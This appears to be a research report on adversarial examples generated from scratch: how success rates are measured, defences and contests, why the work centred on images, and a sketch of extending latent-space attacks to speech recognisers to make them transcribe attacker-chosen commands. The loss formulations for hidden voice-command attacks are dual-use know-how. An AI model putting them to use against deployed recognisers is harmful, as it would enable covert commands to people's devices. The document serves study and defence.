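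Success rates from different papers are even harder to compare because their denominators also differ. Suppose a search starts from 1,000 random latent vectors and finds 700 images on which the classifier disagrees with the intended label, and people confirm that 600 of them match that label. Wang and colleagues would divide the 700 disagreements by the 1,000 attempts, for a success rate of 70%. Song and colleagues would divide the 600 confirmed images by the 700 returned, for a rate of 86%. Of the 1,000 attempts, 60% produced a genuine adversarial example.

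### How often does the generator succeed without a search?

To tell what the search contributes to any of these rates, one must also know how often the same generator fools the classifier without it. This baseline can be high, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment with generated 3D objects. ResNet-50 failed to recognise 97.2% of the adversarial objects, but it also failed to recognise 78.5% of the objects made without an attack. The relative success rate was 92.2%, which is strong evidence that the attack works, but only on the minority of objects that ResNet-50 could recognise without it. Hu and colleagues attribute the classifier's poor recognition of the unattacked objects to the immaturity of 3D generators. Without human labels, one cannot tell how many of the unrecognised objects in that group were badly made and how many were well made but misclassified.

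The error rate on ordinary test images is a poor substitute for this control. Wang and colleagues report that rate for every network they attacked, such as 0.9% for Model A on MNIST, but their main comparison has no row for images from the original generator. Error rates on ordinary test images and unattacked generated images can differ greatly. In *VENOM*, ResNet-50 misclassified 60% of Stable Diffusion's unattacked pictures of the ImageNet classes.

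A proper control would use the same generator and intended labels but draw latent vectors at random, and people would label the images under the same voting rule. In the example with 10,000 images, this control would yield 98 genuine mistakes, or about 1% of draws. A search that produced genuine mistakes from 60% of its starting points would have raised that rate about sixtyfold. Neither rate is available for Song and colleagues' search. Dunn and colleagues' comparison with an ordinary GAN is the closest to such a control, but it tests retraining the generator, not searching its latent space.

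## What can a defender do?

Adversarial training and certified defences both start from a labelled image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the norm bound as a way of spreading labels. Nearby images get the original's label, so a program can check the model's answers without asking a person. A generated image of a 3 is usually not close to any labelled image, so the program has no label to check the answer against.

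Brown and colleagues estimated how few images such a check can reach. They took images of 229 by 229 pixels, with 256 possible values per pixel, and let each pixel of the 40,152 ImageNet test images take 32 values near the original. The share of all possible images within reach of a test image is then at most

$$40{,}152 \times \left(\frac{32}{256}\right)^{229^2}.$$

They give the result as $10^{-4494}$, but the formula comes to about $10^{-47354}$. Both figures exaggerate the problem, because nearly all possible images are static that nobody could label. The share of recognisable images that lie near a test image would be more informative, but there is no obvious way to count those.

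Without a distance, a defender can still promise that the model will make no *confident mistakes*. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of images that people label unanimously, and allow the model to abstain. The promise is

$$f(x) \in \{o(x),\ \text{abstain}\} \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{U},$$

where $o$ is again human judgement. This covers generated images, edited images and ordinary photographs alike. No proof like Wong and Kolter's can establish it, because $o$ has no formula. All anyone can do is look for counterexamples, and Brown and colleagues proposed to pay people for finding them.

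### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Google announced the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge in September 2018. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers, given its code and parameters, would try to find an image that it confidently gets wrong. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) explicitly allowed new bird images from a generative model, so examples generated without a source input were eligible.

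To exclude ambiguous images, the rules required at least three people to examine each submission, and all of them had to answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The bird or bicycle also had to be complete and unobstructed, and to fill at least half the image. Toys and drawings did not count, though photorealistic renderings did. These conditions favour the defender, but an attacker needs only one image that meets them.

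A classifier could abstain on any image an attacker submitted, but the organisers required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary images so that a model that always abstained could not win. A model could still win by recognising every generated image as synthetic and abstaining on it. Abstaining is reasonable for a home assistant that can ask its owner to repeat a command, but less so for a car that may need to stop.

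Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that survived 90 days of attacks, and the other half to people who broke defences, in small prizes. The organisers would decide the total amount later. They planned to publish the attack images every week, and each new defence would have to withstand all the images already published.

Before opening the contest, Brown and colleagues ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, all of which edit existing images. Two make small changes to the pixels, and the third rotates and shifts the picture. To show that success in the warm-up need not mean much, they wrote a defence that stopped both pixel attacks without making the classifier any better at recognising birds. It added random noise to the input and rounded the output to 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the boundary that one attack had to follow, and the rounding hid the small changes in confidence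 that the other relied on.

The leaderboard kept by Brown and colleagues shows a December 2019 submission from Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato with 100% accuracy on all three attacks, measured on the 80% of images where the model was most confident. In April 2020 the organisers were checking this result and preparing to launch the full contest, according to the copy of the project page at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Brown and colleagues' code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to a listing updated in December 2025. The full contest seems never to have opened, so it produced no result for from-scratch examples.

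### Training on generated examples

A defender can generate adversarial images, label them and add them to the training data. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. The defender loses this advantage when the attacker can respond to the retrained model.

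Dunn and colleagues' experiment on MNIST, which used from-scratch examples, fits this account. Training defeated the search with a fixed generator, but when the attacker kept retraining the generator, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Poursaeed and colleagues' training improved accuracy on ordinary images, which is a different benefit from resisting attacks.

Generated images can also serve as ordinary extra training data. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained generators on a classifier's original training set and added the generated images to that set. They aimed for robustness to norm-bounded perturbations, so any improvement they found concerns edited images.

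### Measuring distance more as people do

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, kept the original image but replaced the pixel norm with a distance closer to human perception. Their measure, LPIPS, passes two images through a neural network and compares the activations inside it. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, rescaled so that no layer dominates merely because it is large, the distance is

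$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2.$$

*Perceptual adversarial training* then looks for the worst image within a fixed distance of each training image and adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to get it right:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde x, x)\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(\tilde x), y)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss and $y$ the known label of $x$. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel is a large change in any pixel norm, although people barely notice it. A perceptual distance can be small for such a shift, so a single limit on that distance can cover many kinds of edit. Laidlaw and colleagues tested one such distance, LPIPS, against about 14,000 human judgements of whether two images were the same. Across the attacks they studied, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

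They then tested classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes with five kinds of edit, including recolouring and spatial distortion, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five. Perceptual training reached 32.5% accuracy, although it used none of these attacks. Training on $\ell_2$ perturbations reached 12.3%, and on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations 0.5%. But Laidlaw and colleagues' own strongest attack, which searches within a limit on perceptual distance, reduced the perceptually trained classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

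All of these tests used edited photographs. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish their threat model from the unrestricted one, as they must, because the objective above uses a labelled $x$ to define the region to search and to supply the $y$ to train towards. The method also measures distance with a neural network, and Gilmer and colleagues had already warned that the best similarity measures depend on the same kind of network whose robustness is in question.

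### Purifying the input

A diffusion model can clean an image before the classifier receives it. The defender adds random noise, which drowns out small adversarial changes, and lets the diffusion model remove the noise again. DiffPure is the best-known defence of this kind. In the usual formula, an image $x$ becomes

$$x_k = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\;n,$$

where each entry of $n$ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $a$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the defender adds more noise. With $a = 0.9$, a pixel change of 0.03 shrinks to about 0.028, while the noise has a typical size of 0.32. The denoiser then redraws the fine detail according to what it learned from ordinary images. A pen stroke that turns a pixel from black to white still leaves a difference of 0.95, so it usually survives.

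Purification has to preserve visible shapes, or it would also erase the digits, so an attack that works through visible shapes or objects may pass through largely intact. An image from a diffusion model may also already be close to what the purifier treats as normal, leaving little to correct.

Collins and colleagues found that cropping, rotating and removing colour stopped most of AdvDiff's images but few of NatADiff's, which supports this distinction. Both sets of images were generated from scratch, but these transformations are not diffusion purification, so the result is only indirect evidence about DiffPure.

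Attackers can also target the purifier. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists image attacks on DiffPure that compute gradients back through the denoising steps, one segment at a time. It also covers four diffusion defences for other models, three for text classifiers and one for language models that accept images. No published attack of this kind had been designed to break any of these four, so their reported robustness remains largely untested.

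### Detecting synthetic images

A system that should receive only photographs could use a detector to reject images that look generated. The detector wouldn't need to know an image's true label, and in the contest it could decide when to abstain. It would also reject harmless generated images, which matters little for a passport check but a lot for a website where people post them.

Gilmer and colleagues explain that statistical detectors can work well against a fixed attack, but an attacker who knows the detector can search for images that pass it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many early detectors this way, though those detectors looked for perturbations. An attacker generating examples from scratch could add the detector's score to the loss, just as Song and colleagues added the auxiliary classifier's.

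For images generated from scratch, the closest measurements of detection come from tests of people rather than programs. People could usually pick out Song and colleagues' generated digits, but not Poursaeed and colleagues' StyleGAN images. Better generators seem to have made detection by eye much harder, although an automatic detector might use traces that people cannot see.

Even a perfect detector would not help with the manufactured stop sign, because once someone has printed the sign and put it up, the car's camera takes a genuine photograph of it.

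### Would an attacker bother?

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that someone attacking a stop sign would optimise an adversarial example, since knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones even when there is no attacker.

Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about digital images with what they call the *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. The Madry network that Song and colleagues attacked has an accuracy of 98.4% on ordinary digits, so an attacker would need to submit about 60 digits on average. The latent search needs the network's parameters and at least 100 gradient steps per attempt. Gilmer and colleagues also fooled a network with Madry's defence in a median of six attempts by drawing randomly placed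 lines across digits.

They mainly criticize the norm bound. They found no real system where an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change, whereas spammers already compose images from scratch to get past filters. Their argument therefore supports studying attackers who choose their own inputs, but it also suggests that such attackers seldom need a generator and a gradient.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this paper and the contest proposal, disagreed with part of it. In his view, the number of errors in a model matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. By that standard, the latent search has an advantage over the test set attack, because the attacker chooses both what the image shows and the label the model gives it. However, the images it produced did not work well against other models.

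Goodfellow also argued that a defence should be judged by how often attackers are likely to appear. Suppose that a defence causes an extra share $\Delta$ of errors on ordinary inputs and prevents a share $R$ of errors on attacked ones. If all errors cost the same, it is worthwhile only when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

$$\frac{\Delta}{\Delta + R}.$$

Perceptual training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 89.1% to 72.6% and raised accuracy under the five attacks from 0% to 32.5%. It therefore reduces total errors only if attacks make up more than $16.5/49.0$, or about a third, of all inputs. Few systems face that many attacks, though a single error under attack may do far more harm than an ordinary one.

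There are reasons to study unusual attacks besides the chance that criminals will use them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also treats robustness as a measure of how far machine perception differs from human perception. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) object that researchers usually test a defence on the attack it was trained against, although developers are unlikely to know every attack in advance. Such tests can be very misleading. Laidlaw and colleagues' classifier trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations was right 55.7% of the time under that attack but only 4.6% of the time under spatial distortion. Song and colleagues exposed a similar gap when their images, generated from scratch, fooled certified networks.

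However, dropping the bound makes progress harder to measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness within a norm bound a necessary but not sufficient condition, and say it let researchers compare methods numerically. They argue that work on language models, where attackers may submit any input, has lost much of this clarity. They consider even the bounded problem largely unsolved. Every perturbation-based adversarial example is also an unrestricted one, so a classifier that cannot abstain will not resist unrestricted examples until it resists perturbation-based ones.

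A filter for prohibited pictures is a more plausible target for from-scratch attacks than a stop sign, because the attacker needs people to see particular content and the filter to miss it. If the site bans users after a failed upload, an attacker who tries images at random loses an account with each failure. The attacker could avoid this by searching on a private copy of a similar filter, but only if images that fool the copy also fool the site's filter. The site can also let users report what the filter misses. In other systems, a second kind of input can help. Gilmer and colleagues note that the iPhone's face unlock uses a depth map as well as a picture, so fooling the picture classifier alone would not be enough.

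## Why has most of this work been done on images?

Researchers have studied attacks on image classifiers far more than attacks on speech recognisers or text models. *FRAME* (2025) counts papers by field since 2010, covering many kinds of attack against machine learning, including data poisoning and privacy attacks. Computer vision accounts for 56% of these papers and cybersecurity for 21%. From 2017 to 2021, as vision research rose to its peak, it produced three times as many papers as cybersecurity and ten times as many as language.

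These figures are rough because a language model extracted the details from each paper, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. The database queries also named fields such as computer vision and cybersecurity, which may have favoured papers in those fields. Still, these problems probably don't account for a gap of ten to one.

Researchers outside computer vision also favour images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) covers more than 400 papers from three years at six leading venues for computer vision and machine learning. Even at the machine-learning venues, most of the work on attacks and defences used visual models. Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, list about three dozen papers on adversarial examples for sound. The two surveys chose papers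 differently, so their counts allow only a rough comparison.

The newest work still rarely concerns speech, although it now covers language models as well as images. Nicholas Carlini's list of adversarial-example papers stopped in September 2025 at 13,697 entries. Waseda University's *New pages* announced a continuation that uses a classifier trained on the old entries to select new papers. The continuation lists 226 papers for August 2026, and only three of their titles mention speech or audio. Those three papers concern a backdoor in speech enhancement, a denial-of-service attack on speech language models, and a defence against generated talking faces. None is about making a recogniser transcribe speech wrongly. Dozens of titles concern language models and the agents built on them.

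These counts don't separate from-scratch examples from other attacks, but the response to individual papers gives some indication. In separate papers, Wang, Dunn, Poursaeed, Dai and their respective colleagues all compared their image attacks with Song and colleagues' search. In 2022, Qu and colleagues published a method for synthesising adversarial speech without a source recording. By June 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed seven citations of their paper. Crossref doesn't record every citation, and the paper came out four years after Song and colleagues', but seven is few for the first years of a new line of research.

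### Domain names, text and hidden voice commands

Two years before Song and colleagues' paper, *DeepDGA* (Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar, 2016) described an attack that generated domain names rather than images, without a source input. Malware often has to contact a server that its operator controls. Defenders could block a fixed address, so many malware families use an algorithm that keeps producing new domain names. Anderson and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a million popular domains, then turned it into a GAN and trained it to produce names that are hard to tell from legitimate ones. In each round, the generator learned to produce names that were harder to detect, and the detector adjusted to them.

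The names also got past a different type of classifier, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that the random forest detected fewer of them after each round, with little further decline after the third. The survey also describes CharBot, which changes two random characters in a valid name. CharBot is roughly comparable to a perturbation attack because it modifies an existing input, while DeepDGA is closer to the latent search.

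When Song and colleagues submitted their paper to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2018, a reviewer named DeepDGA as earlier work on the same theme. The reviewer conceded that adversarial images and domain names have different objectives, but asked Song and colleagues to tone down their claim to be the first to go beyond norm-bounded perturbations.

A malware domain is malicious because of what its operator does with it, however harmless its name looks, so Anderson and colleagues knew the correct label of every name they generated without needing crowd workers to confirm it. For the same reason, their names are not quite from-scratch adversarial examples in the sense used for images. A person would probably take such a name for a legitimate one too, so the detector's mistake doesn't conflict with human perception.

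Text is a partial exception. Zhao and colleagues applied their latent-space method to sentences as well as images, but they started from existing sentences. Attackers of language models often write whole prompts from scratch, but most of these prompts aren't adversarial examples as this report uses the term. When a prompt gets a model to give forbidden instructions, the model has usually interpreted the request much as a person would, and the failure is in its response.

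Speech had its own early case in the hidden voice commands of 2015 and 2016, which people hear as noise but a speech recogniser transcribes as commands. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain that such attacks synthesise new audio and cannot modify an existing recording. They compare them with fooling images, which also have no human label for the model's answer to contradict. Before 2018, researchers had not yet synthesised attack audio that people understand as speech saying something different from what the recogniser transcribes.

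### Labels and ready-made targets

Song and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can make adversarial examples in many domains, but they study only image classification and don't give a reason. They wanted labels that crowd workers would find easy, but this explains only why they chose some image datasets over others.

The same concern plausibly discouraged work on speech, though this is an inference. The images made against each certified network took 50,000 judgements, each made by clicking a button. Listening once to a three-second recording for each judgement would have taken about 42 hours, not counting the time to type transcripts. Workers would need to type only if the recordings contained sentences. They could label a single spoken digit with the same buttons they used for a written one, so this difficulty need not have ruled out a small experiment on speech.

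A better-documented reason is that trained image classifiers were available to attack. Song and colleagues tested certified defences on MNIST because they could get trained classifiers for it directly from the researchers who had built the defences. This made the comparison fair, since nobody could object that the attackers had trained the defence badly. Each new result on MNIST gave other researchers another reason to use it. Dunn and colleagues later attacked one of the same networks, and Wang and colleagues also began with MNIST.

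Speech researchers also had models to attack. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open implementation of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, using recordings from Mozilla's public Common Voice collection. *FRAME* reports that white-box attacks make up about 55% of its records in both vision and speech, and attributes this to accessible model architectures and datasets.

Speech probably lacked a well-known defence for attackers to defeat. Song and colleagues' result was striking because small perturbations had largely stopped working on the certified digit classifiers. In the same year, Carlini and Wagner were still showing that small perturbations could make a speech recogniser return any chosen sentence. If faint noise can already control a recogniser, fooling it with a newly synthesised sentence reveals less about its weaknesses. No one gives this as a reason for avoiding speech,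 but it fits the order in which the papers appeared.

Speech researchers took the norm bound from vision research. Carlini and Wagner note that most image researchers had settled on such norms, and they follow the convention by limiting the loudest point of the added sound. Another reviewer for NeurIPS remarked that these norms are not the best measure for vision and became dominant because they are mathematically convenient. Song and colleagues were responding to a restriction that image researchers had adopted first and studied longest, so it makes sense that they worked on images too.

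### When good generators became available

A latent search needs a fast generator whose outputs reliably match the requested label. GANs for small images met both conditions by 2017. Song and colleagues say they chose the AC-GAN for its reliable conditioning and image quality. This early advantage was limited, however. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that GANs struggled with larger and more complex images, which left it unclear whether the method would work on ImageNet.

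Speech synthesis is much older than GANs, but the older systems, which joined recorded fragments or controlled a parametric model of the voice, were less suitable. Liu and colleagues describe their speech as often artificial and unnatural. An attacker could still use an unnatural voice, since people can understand it, but the attack would be easier to notice.

The next systems sounded better but generated sound in a way that suits gradient search badly. A *vocoder* is the part of a speech system that turns acoustic features, such as pitch and the strength of each frequency, into a waveform. WaveNet, which researchers soon used as a vocoder, produces the waveform one sample at a time, and each sample depends on those before it:

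$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\, c)$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th sample, $T$ is the number of samples, and $c$ stands for the acoustic features. A two-second command at 16,000 samples a second has $T = 32{,}000$, so the network must run 32,000 times in sequence. A search with 200 steps would need 6.4 million runs, and each step would also have to backpropagate the gradient through all 32,000 runs. The same search with an image GAN needs only 200 forward and 200 backward passes through the generator.

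WaveNet's random sampling also complicates the attack. At each point, WaveNet returns probabilities for a set of possible sample values, and the system draws one at random. A small change in the probabilities usually leaves the draw unchanged and occasionally switches it to another value, so the attacker needs an approximation to get a useful gradient through that step.

These difficulties made the search slow but not impossible. Liu and colleagues describe Deep Voice, a system with a WaveNet-based vocoder, as running in real time. At that speed, generating a two-second clip 200 times takes under seven minutes. The backward passes would add to this, and a system built for fast playback might be much slower when it also has to compute gradients. But Carlini and Wagner published an attack that took about an hour of computing for a single example. The claim that slow generators held speech research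 back is an inference from how the systems work, and the computing time alone seems too short to explain several years' delay.

The structure of the systems may have been as much of an obstacle as their speed. Deep Voice uses separately trained models to convert text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, predict the duration and pitch of each one, and then synthesise the audio. An attacker who wanted to change the timing of a sentence would have to pass a gradient from one model to another, including through the step that converts each duration to a whole number of frames. Tacotron and similar systems replaced most of these steps with one network that turns text into a spectrogram, a map of the strength of each frequency over time, but they still needed a vocoder to produce the waveform.

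Around 2020 and 2021, researchers developed fast speech generators that avoid producing audio one sample at a time. VITS, released in 2021, converts text to a waveform with a single trained model and generates the samples in parallel. An attacker can send a gradient through such a model much as Song and colleagues did through their GAN. Qu and colleagues' paper followed in 2022. The delay between suitable generators and the attack was about the same for speech as for images, though two cases cannot establish a pattern.

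### One label or a whole sentence

A digit classifier takes an image of fixed size and returns one of ten labels, whereas a speech recogniser takes a recording of any length and returns text of any length. DeepSpeech divides a two-second recording into 100 frames and gives each frame a probability for each of 28 symbols (the letters, a space and a special blank). There are $28^{100}$, or about $10^{145}$, possible sequences of symbols, although many of them reduce to the same text. The attacker therefore needs a loss that applies to a whole phrase, rather than one that raises the score of a single label from a short list.

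Accepting any wrong answer, as Song and colleagues did when attacking the certified digit classifiers, doesn't help much with speech either. Carlini and Wagner point out that an untargeted attack on speech might only turn "sentence" into "sentense", which is of little use to an attacker. A useful attack therefore usually has to be targeted, meaning it must produce one particular text.

Before Carlini and Wagner, the leading targeted attack on speech recognition was Houdini, which could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original. Its developers wrote, in a passage that Carlini and Wagner quote, that targeted attacks seemed "much more challenging" for speech recognition than for artificial vision.

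Carlini and Wagner then showed that targeting a sentence was easier than it had seemed. They chose ten wrong transcripts for each of 100 recordings, and their attack produced the chosen transcript in all 1,000 cases, with every word spelled correctly. They had full access to the model and fed it the altered files directly, without playing them through a loudspeaker. Still, the result came in the same year as Song and colleagues' paper, so the difficulty of targeting a sentence cannot by itself explain why speech stayed behind for the next four years.

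Fooling a speech recogniser may be harder for an attacker who synthesises the speech than for one who perturbs a recording. A perturbation attack on a two-second clip can adjust 32,000 samples independently, and the added sound need not resemble speech. A generator restricts the search to sounds that it can produce from a given text, and people must still understand that text. This smaller set may contain no recording that the model transcribes as the attacker's chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner's success rate with perturbations is therefore weak evidence of how well a search of a speech generator's latent space would work.

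### Why text resists gradient search

Adversarial examples are harder to generate for text because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.51 and still have a valid image, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". A language model looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table that gives its embedding, which is a list of numbers. The gradient indicates how to change the embedding, but the result generally doesn't match any word.

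One way around this is to use the gradient to rank replacements. If $e$ is the embedding of the present word, $e'$ that of a candidate, and $h$ the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to $e$, then replacing the word changes the loss by roughly

$$(e' - e)\cdot h.$$

This estimate is reliable only for small steps, and replacing a word is a large one, so the attacker has to run the model on promising candidates to check them. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a ten-word sentence has about 200,000 possible single-word replacements and 18 billion two-word replacements, many of which would produce nonsense or change the meaning.

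A generator does not remove the problem, because it must output actual words even though its latent vector can change smoothly. A small change to the vector usually leaves every word the same, so the target model's answer does not change and the gradient is zero, while a slightly larger change may replace a word. Attackers can smooth these jumps by giving the target model a weighted average of several embeddings during the search, or they can avoid gradients and sample many latent vectors, as Zhao and colleagues did with images.

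Surveys from the period confirm that text received less attention. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes itself as the first comprehensive review of attacks on neural text models, six years after researchers had found the effect in images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) also reports that researchers had explored text much less than images. The explanation that discrete words caused the delay is again an inference. Discrete symbols did not prevent generation altogether, since DeepDGA generated domain names, which are also strings of separate characters. However, Anderson and colleagues had to solve several problems in training their GAN to produce them.

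The mathematical obstacle is the same in 2026, but it no longer keeps researchers away from text, because language models can write fluent candidates that an attacker can test without using gradients. Waseda University's list includes many papers on attacking language models, which suggests that researchers now have a stronger reason to work on text than on almost anything else.

### Why speech has not caught up

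The few citations of Qu and colleagues' paper and the few speech titles in August 2026 suggest that work on from-scratch attacks on speech did not grow after 2021, as it should have if slow generators had been the main obstacle. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also describes audio as one of the less-represented modalities, and needed targeted searches to cover it adequately. Slow generators may explain why the work on speech began late, but not why so little followed.

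Human checking is one remaining obstacle. Faster synthesis makes it easy to produce thousands of sentences, but people still have to listen to them. Listeners may also agree on most of a sentence but disagree about one word, which a row of ten buttons cannot record. A second speech recogniser used as the judge would have the same weakness as a second image classifier.

The lack of earlier results for speech is probably another obstacle. Someone who develops a new image attack can run it on ResNet-50 and compare it with half a dozen published methods. A researcher who synthesises adversarial speech has few published methods to compare with and must justify more of the experimental design. This explanation is also inferred, but it would explain how the imbalance could persist after its original causes had gone.

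Attackers of voice assistants also have simpler methods. Liu and colleagues describe a 2017 Burger King commercial in which an ordinary voice asked Google's assistant about the Whopper, and speakers in people's homes read out the Wikipedia article. A television presenter's joke also caused Amazon Echo devices to try to order a dollhouse. Neither case required an adversarial example, because the devices correctly recognised what was said. An attacker needs one only when listeners must not notice the command. However, Gilmer and colleagues make a similar objection to adversarial stop signs, and researchers still worked on images.

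Researchers who study the security of speech systems often work on other attacks. Waseda University's list for July 2026 includes at least five titles about speech. Four are about backdoors, which an attacker plants in a model during training, and the fifth is *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*.

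## What changes when the output is speech?

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that a speech recogniser returned sentences they had chosen. In theory, most of their method still works if a speech generator replaces the recording.

Let $x'$ be the source recording, $\delta$ the sound that the attacker adds to it, and $t$ the transcript that the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner look for the $\delta$ that minimises

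$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dB}(\delta) - \mathrm{dB}(x') \le \tau.$$

The loss $\ell$, weighted by $c$, is large when the recogniser is far from returning $t$. The constraint compares the loudest point of the added sound with the loudest point of the recording, in decibels. The search lowers $\tau$ each time it finds a sound that works, and stops when it can find no quieter one. The added sound averaged −31 dB, meaning its peak amplitude was about 2.8% of the recording's.

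Each extra character in the chosen sentence raised the required distortion by about 0.1 dB. Making the recogniser transcribe classical music as a sentence required an added sound at −20 dB, or a tenth of the music's peak. Making it return nothing was much easier, since an added sound more than 45 dB below the speech was enough. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why long recordings were easier to attack than short ones. The attacker can silence unneeded sounds in a long recording, while a short one may lack sounds required for the chosen sentence.

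### The loss for a whole sentence

The attack targets DeepSpeech, a recogniser that assigns probabilities to letters, spaces and blanks in each frame. Many sequences of these symbols produce the same text. *Connectionist temporal classification* (CTC) turns a sequence into text by merging consecutive repeats and then deleting the blanks.

Suppose that the attacker wants "cat" from a recording of only four frames. With a hyphen for the blank, seven sequences reduce to that word: ccat, caat, catt, -cat, c-at, ca-t and cat-. Each is an *alignment* of "cat". Suppose also that the recogniser gives these probabilities:

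| Frame | c | a | t | blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The probability of an alignment is the product of its four entries, so "catt" has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.216$. The seven alignments together have a probability of 0.577, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, about 0.55. In general,

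$$\ell(x,t) = -\log \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(t)} \prod_i f_i(\pi_i \mid x),$$

where $\Pi(t)$ is the set of alignments of $t$ and $f_i(\pi_i \mid x)$ is the probability of symbol $\pi_i$ in frame $i$.

Because of the sum, the attacker doesn't have to decide when each letter should occur. The word "cat" has about 1.4 billion alignments in the 100 frames of a two-second recording, but a standard algorithm adds up their probabilities without listing them. Double letters need an extra frame for a blank between them, because otherwise they merge. The only alignment of "add" in four frames is therefore "ad-d".

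The recogniser must choose one text to return. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable symbol in each frame, which gives "catt" here, and reduces it to "cat". *Beam search* follows several candidates and compares their total probabilities. Carlini and Wagner also tried a loss that stops rewarding a letter once it is the most probable one in its frame. This lowered the average distortion from −31 to −38 dB, but the attack worked reliably only against greedy decoding.

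Not every recogniser uses CTC. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked Lingvo, which writes its transcript one piece at a time and takes the earlier pieces into account. OpenAI's Whisper also works this way. For such a model, the loss is

$$\ell(x,t) = -\sum_k \log f(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1},\,x),$$

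where $t_k$ is the $k$-th piece of the chosen transcript. The rest of the attack can stay the same.

### Replacing the recording with a generator

Now remove the source recording. A text-to-speech generator $g$ takes a latent vector $z$ and a text $y$, such as "Open the door please". This text replaces the class label of the image attacks. The chosen transcript $t$, such as "Close the window for me", replaces the wrong class. The attacker wants to solve

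$$\min_z\; \ell(g(z,y),\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad o(g(z,y)) = y,$$

where $o$ is what human listeners hear.

There is no formula for $o$, so the search needs a substitute, as it did for images. One could translate Song and colleagues' three terms directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_f(g(z,y),\,t) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2\,\ell_c(g(z,y),\,y)$$

The first term makes the target recogniser $f$ return "Close the window for me". The second uses $\mathcal{L}_1$, the image search's penalty on movement in latent space, to keep the voice near its random starting point. The third keeps a different recogniser $c$ returning "Open the door please". This loss only illustrates how the image attack extends to speech, and doesn't come from a published attack. As with digits, the third term relies on $c$ and $f$ making different mistakes. This assumption is safer for speech, because attacks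 that produce a chosen sentence on one recogniser rarely produce it on another.

Each step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. The calculation runs backwards from the transcript's loss through the recogniser's network to the features $\phi$ that the network receives, and then to the waveform $w$. Carlini and Wagner could stop there, since they were adjusting the waveform itself. With a generator, the calculation has to continue through the vocoder to the acoustic features $a$ and from there to the latent vector:

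$$\nabla_z \ell = \left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial w}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi \ell$$

Every stage must therefore be differentiable, or the attacker needs an approximation for it. The vocoder has to be included, because passing the generator's acoustic features directly to the recogniser would leave no sound to play to anyone. The words of $y$ stay fixed throughout, so the search avoids the problem that makes gradient attacks on text awkward.

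The length of the chosen transcript is rarely an obstacle. "Close the window for me" has 23 characters, counting spaces, and no double letters, so it fits into 23 frames, or 0.46 seconds at 50 frames a second. Saying "Open the door please" takes longer. The attacker can also choose to speak a longer sentence, or one that sounds more like the chosen transcript, which isn't possible with somebody else's recording.

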